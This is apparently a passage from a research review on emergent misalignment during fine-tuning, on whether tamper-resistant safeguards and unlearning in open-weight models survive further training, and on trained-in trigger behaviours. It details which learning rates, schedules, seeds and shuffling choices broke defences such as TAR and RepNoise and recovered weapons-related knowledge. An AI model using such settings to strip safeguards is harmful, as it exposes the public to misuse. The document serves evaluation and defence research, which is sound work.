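The settings were the same, so they can't explain this pattern. But some requests leave less room for harm. For example, it is hard to write a summary of a mathematical passage that is both coherent and dangerous. Prompts that a language model had rated as offering more opportunity for harm did produce more misaligned answers.

### Misalignment rises as the loss falls

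*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the study in which varying the learning-rate schedule made so little difference, also compared training loss with behaviour in Phi-4 and two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. The training data included insecure code and bad advice about medicine, money and car maintenance. In most cases, each halving of the loss added about the same amount of harm. In a few, such as Phi-4 on financial advice, the loss fell too quickly and then levelled off, which left little to compare.

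This can be consistent with the finding that misalignment appears only after the task is complete. Suppose the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5 by step 8 and to 0.25 by the end of the run. The coding score may reach its maximum during the first halving, while the second halving adds as much misalignment as the first. If the evaluation can detect only the combined misalignment from both halvings, misalignment will seem to start after the model has learned the task. Training "past the task" then means continuing to reduce the loss after the task score has stopped improving.

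The same study also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated answers caused some too. Part of the decline in alignment as loss falls may therefore be a general side effect of fine-tuning, like the one Schreiber and Goldstein subtract with their secure-code control. Training models on a harmful and a harmless dataset to several levels of loss, and plotting the gap in alignment at each level, would show how much of the decline is due to the harmful content.

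### Why broad misalignment is easy to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing in any other way. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why this rarely happens. They trained such a model by adding a KL penalty that kept its answers on other subjects close to the original model's. They compared it with a model trained on the bad advice without the penalty, which had become broadly misaligned.

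The broad solution was more *efficient*, meaning that it reached a lower training loss with a smaller change to the weights. It was also more *stable*. When the researchers added random noise to the trained weights, its loss rose more slowly than the narrow solution's. When they removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned. *Follow the Gradient* also reports from this work that the broad solution had more influence on ordinary pretraining text.

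One possible reason is that a narrow rule depends on detecting whether each question is medical, and a single mistake can add a lot to the loss. Suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on 19 out of 20 medical questions, but misclassifies the twentieth as non-medical and gives it 0.05. Its average loss is 0.20. A model that gives every bad answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, although it is less confident on most questions.

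Other work suggests that the broad solution uses features the model already has. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified internal features that correspond to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona". It also found emergent misalignment in models without safety training, so the loss of safety training can't be the only cause.

In the *BLOCK-EM* experiments, penalising changes to 20 internal features linked to misalignment kept misalignment low for one epoch, but it gradually returned over further epochs, even under strong penalties. *BLOCK-EM* attributes the return to the model producing the same behaviour in other ways.

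These results seem at odds with the step-8 checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1, which learned to write insecure code without any penalty in training, yet showed almost no sign of wider misalignment. Insecure code may be easier to learn narrowly than bad medical advice, or the checkpoint may already have moved in the broad direction, but not far enough for wider misalignment to appear. Soligo and colleagues saw the second pattern in some models trained with a weak KL penalty, where wider misalignment appeared only when the researchers scaled up the learned change.

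The same test would work on the step-8 checkpoint. Multiplying its LoRA change by three to five would roughly match the farthest the full run could have moved the weights. If the scaled model became misaligned, the later steps had mostly moved the weights further in the same direction. If it stayed aligned, or merely became incoherent, the later steps had added a change that was not present at step 8.

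### Claims about data, scale and thresholds

The educational control, the medical results and the differences between kinds of request are good evidence that the data cause emergent misalignment. It is less clear which property of the data is responsible. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples restored its behaviour, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the lengths were similar, the second round misaligned the model again.

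Answer length may have had part of its effect through the optimizer, since longer answers probably make Adam's steps larger. Rao and colleagues also saw smaller gradient norms during the safe phase and inferred that safe data needed weaker updates. That doesn't follow if they used Adam, as is usual, because Adam cancels most of a difference in gradient size. The batch size is also uncertain. The paper lists it as 2, but 40 examples in five steps means 8 per step, presumably through gradient accumulation.

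Some of the reported misalignment may also come from the scoring. The forum post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that counted as emergently misaligned after training on ordinary, harmless datasets. Based on a reading of the model's answers, the post concludes that the usual method counts several kinds of reply as misaligned when it shouldn't. A matched control reduces this problem because both models are scored the same way.

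Emergent misalignment occurs in models far smaller than 200 billion parameters, so that size is not a general threshold. Betley and colleagues had already found it in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code. *BLOCK-EM* reports that one epoch (93 steps) of training on bad financial advice raised the misalignment of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0% to about 40%. Size may still affect how strongly a model responds to a given dataset, but the 13-model correlation can't establish this while the learning rates are unknown.

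The evidence doesn't support a universal safe number of steps either. A model trained on insecure code can learn nearly the whole task before broad misalignment becomes measurable, and more training on the same examples can then produce it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the competing explanations of emergent misalignment each rest on different data, models and training setups, so they can't be tested against each other. Reporting the summed learning rate and the distance the weights moved at every checkpoint, for both harmful and control data, would at least make the training comparable.

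## Do safeguards survive further training?

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and train it further, so developers want safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The usual evidence is a step count, as in "the safeguard survived 500 steps". Researchers make similar claims about *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, and about behaviours they deliberately trained into a model. Any safeguard would survive 500 steps at a learning rate of zero, so a step count is evidence only if the steps changed the model enough to remove an ordinary safeguard.

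*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which trains a safeguard against simulated fine-tuning runs of 64 steps each. The researchers applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress knowledge covered by WMDP, a multiple-choice test related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. On the biology questions, the original model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. Across 26 different fine-tuning tests, the TAR model's average score after fine-tuning was 35.2%. In the same tests, the score of a model treated with RMU, an existing unlearning method, rose from 31.2% to 64.9%.

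### Five hundred steps can be a strong or a weak test

All 26 tests ran for 500 steps, but their learning rates and optimizers varied. The table shows how far four of the tests could have moved a weight of 0.02 with a steady gradient.

| Test, 500 steps at a constant rate | Summed learning rate | Possible travel, share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 4e-5 | 0.020 | 100% |
| AdamW, 2e-5 | 0.010 | 50% |
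| AdamW, 2e-6 | 0.001 | 5% |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 4e-5 | 0.020 | about 0.01% |

Gradient descent barely moves the weight because it doesn't rescale the gradient. The last row assumes a momentum of 0.9 and a gradient norm of 1, spread evenly over 8 billion weights. The TAR model's gradients were much larger at first, so the weight probably moved farther than that row shows. Two tests used gradient descent at learning rates suited to Adam, and two more used Adadelta, whose default learning rate in PyTorch is 1.

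The published averages are consistent with these four tests having almost no effect. If they had left the RMU model at 31.2% and the other 22 had restored it to 70.5%, its average would be 64.5%, close to the reported 64.9%. The same arithmetic suggests that the tests at 2e-6 did break RMU, so a small sum can be enough against an ordinary safeguard. The five-step attack on Llama-2 had a sum of only 0.00025. RMU therefore works as a positive control, and TAR's advantage over it is real within this set of tests. Leaving out the four doubtful tests would raise TAR's average only to about 36.5%.

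Comparing step counts between papers is harder because learning rates can differ too. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* gives 10,000 steps for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper that builds safeguards by filtering the pretraining data. At a learning rate of 2e-6, those 10,000 steps would have the same summed learning rate as 500 steps at 4e-5, despite being 20 times as many.

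### Small changes in the test

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated some of its tests on the released biology model with five random seeds each, and added a schedule of their own. All runs below used 1,000 steps and a peak learning rate of 2e-5.

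| Schedule and batch size | Summed learning rate | TAR paper's result | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 32 | 0.020 | No recovery | Above 60% in the best run |
| Constant, 64 | 0.020 | About 45% | Above 60% in the best run |
| 30 warmup steps, then constant, 64 | 0.020 | No recovery | Above 60% in the best run |
| 100 warmup steps, then cosine decay, 64 | 0.010 | Not tested | Large recovery in every run |

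The last test was the most reliable even though its summed learning rate was half that of the others, so a larger sum does not always make a test stronger. With a constant rate, the loss surged in the first few steps and the model sometimes never recovered. Qi, Wei and colleagues suspect that very large early gradients caused oversized updates, but Adam's first step moves each weight by about one learning rate, however large the gradient is. More likely, the loss around TAR's weights is so steep that even a normal step does damage.

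The large early gradients may also have stayed in Adam's second moment and slowed the rest of the run. If so, a 500-step test moved the weights much less than 500 full-sized steps would have. Logging the distance from the starting weights would have shown whether this happened, but neither paper reports it.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to a bug. Hugging Face's data sampler overrode their random seeds, so the tests reused data orders from TAR's own training. After fixing this, they found that robustness varied between seeds at 1,000 steps but was consistent at 500 for nearly all their tests, and they now claim resistance to hundreds of steps. Testing with a single seed can easily miss a failure that occurs only with some seeds. If a test breaks a safeguard in 40% of runs, the chance of missing the failure is 60% with one run and 8% with five.

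RepNoise, a defence by Rosati and colleagues, had similar problems. It pushes a model's internal representations of harmful answers towards random noise, and its developers reported a refusal rate over 90% after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They tested learning rates from 3e-5 to 8e-5 and acknowledged that higher ones could break the defence. Their code never shuffled the data. When Qi, Wei and colleagues turned on shuffling and changed nothing else, the worst of five runs at each of the two higher rates was almost as harmful as the undefended model. The defence failed more consistently when they used Hugging Face's trainer instead of the original, with the same nominal settings.

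Averages can hide such failures. LoRA training largely broke TAR, but only two of the 28 tests in the paper's first version used LoRA. In a set of 26 tests, one complete failure raises the average by just 1.6 points. A claim that nobody can remove a safeguard depends on the worst result, so a paper should report that result separately.

### Checking whether unlearning removed the knowledge

Suppose a model fails questions about certain facts after unlearning, and answers them correctly after a little more training. It may have kept the facts all along, or the new training may have taught them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separated these explanations by splitting the forgotten facts into independent groups. They retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others that nobody could infer from the first group.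 They then compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

```
recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining
                / accuracy of the original model after retraining
```

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights. In a further control, a model that had never seen one set of invented facts reached at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining, not far above guessing.

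They tested six learning rates from 1e-7 to 3.2e-6 and kept the best result from six epochs. These rates are not as low as they look, because the optimizer was Lion, which moves every weight by the full learning rate at every step. Adam's average step is shorter when gradients are noisy, so a test with Adam at the same rates would not be equally strong.

The recovery rate needs a correction for guessing. If the original model scores 90% on four-choice questions, a model that guesses at random has a recovery rate of 28%.

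*OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses a different baseline, a model that never trained on the forgotten data. If the unlearned model learns that data faster than the baseline does, it probably retained some of the knowledge. This comparison is fair only when both models train with the same settings.

Some newer evaluations still use a single, mild test. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrains each model on 50 documents for five epochs with a batch size of 4, at a peak learning rate of 1e-5 with linear decay. That is about 65 steps, and the learning rates over those steps sum to 0.00033. The training uses LoRA, for which Hugging Face suggests a rate ten times as high. With a new adapter on a matrix 4,096 wide, this training could change a typical full weight by about 0.4% at most. The paper calls 1e-5 the conservative end of the usual range and cites Deeb and Roger for that range, but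 they used lower rates with a different optimizer.

The TRIAGE paper claims only to rank unlearning methods under one fixed budget, not to measure absolute robustness. A comparison of defences in a larger benchmark shows that even a ranking can change with the strength of the test.

### Searching over the settings

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried 40 configurations for each combination of 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, instead of using a fixed test. For each combination, they kept the most harmful configuration that left the model's general ability largely intact. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. Every model, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 in its worst case.

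They also ran a weaker test, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, a defence called Booster lowered the harm score in this test from 0.56 to 0.07 after they tuned its settings. In the full-strength test, every version of the defences in this comparison scored at least 0.82. Reporting only the weak test would have made Booster look successful. The result is still useful to a company worried about customers who upload mostly harmless data, as long as anyone citing it mentions that limit.

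The optimizer used to install a safeguard may also matter. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) alternates Adam with an optimizer that estimates the gradient from loss values alone, and reports that the resulting unlearning better survived further training of various lengths.

### Damage that looks like removal

A test can also be too strong. At a very high learning rate, a model may become unable to answer anything and score 25% on four-choice questions, the same as a model without the targeted knowledge. A harmful habit can likewise disappear because the model no longer writes coherent text.

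In some of TAR's successes, the test attack left the model broken. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when the model's score on the weapons questions stayed low after an attack, its score on general questions was low too. In one 1,000-step run, the training loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0009 for the correct token. They argue that this is acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's responsibility. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is only to prevent misuse, but a broken model doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

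Deeb and Roger found direct evidence that damaging a model is different from removing knowledge from it. They strengthened RMU until accuracy on knowledge the model should have kept fell to 25%. After retraining, accuracy on the supposedly forgotten facts was still high.

To control for lost general ability, Hossain and colleagues also tested each checkpoint on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, and rejected any configuration that lowered the score by more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the search for the most harmful Qwen3-8B selected a model whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. That model received a high harmfulness score but had probably lost most of the ability that would make it dangerous. General ability also needs to be measured before tampering, because the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro at that stage, compared with 45% for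 the undefended model, partly because it did not follow the required answer format.

A 10% limit is close to the noise in their setup. They used 560 questions, so a score of 45% has a standard error of about 2 points, and the limit allows a drop of 4.5 points. Choosing the most harmful of 40 runs can also favour runs whose ability score was high by chance. Retesting the chosen model on new questions would reduce this problem.

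General tests can miss damage near the targeted topic. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that a later TAR model had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. An evaluation of weapons-related unlearning should therefore also include ordinary biology questions.

Testing several checkpoints shows whether the safeguard or the general ability fails first. *TamperTest* tracks both throughout fine-tuning, whereas most evaluations test only before and after. Plotting both against the distance the weights have moved, as well as the step number, would make runs with different learning rates easier to compare. *RULER* (2026), a study of unlearning outside language models, tries to equalise this distance in advance by training for proportionally fewer epochs at higher learning rates. This makes the sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly equal across runs, but not necessarily the distances.

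### Behaviours that someone trained in

The same reasoning applies to a trained-in behaviour, such as a hidden response to a trigger phrase, but there is less evidence for it. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on invented birthdays and then tried to remove that information. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so little of the information came back. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse. They tested only one such dataset, but the result is a reason not to assume that fine-tuned behaviours are as persistent as pretrained knowledge.

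To test whether a safeguard survives further training, a researcher could train a second copy of the model to have a harmless habit, such as ending every answer with the same phrase, and then give both copies the same further training. Whether the habit survives shows whether that training was strong enough to remove an ordinary learned behaviour.

| Behaviour under study | Harmless habit | General ability | Interpretation |
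|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | Persists | Intact | The test was probably too weak |
| Persists | Disappears | Intact | Evidence of unusual persistence |
| Disappears | Disappears | Intact | The behaviour did not survive this test |
| Disappears | Disappears | Collapses | General damage could explain the loss |

The two behaviours should be equally strong at the start, and the further training data should not target either one more directly. The comparison needs several learning rates and seeds, because the useful range of rates may be narrow. If every rate that removes the habit also ruins the model's general ability, the experiment can't distinguish removal of the habit from general damage. It also can't show whether the habit survived at other rates because it is persistent or because the training was too weak to test it.
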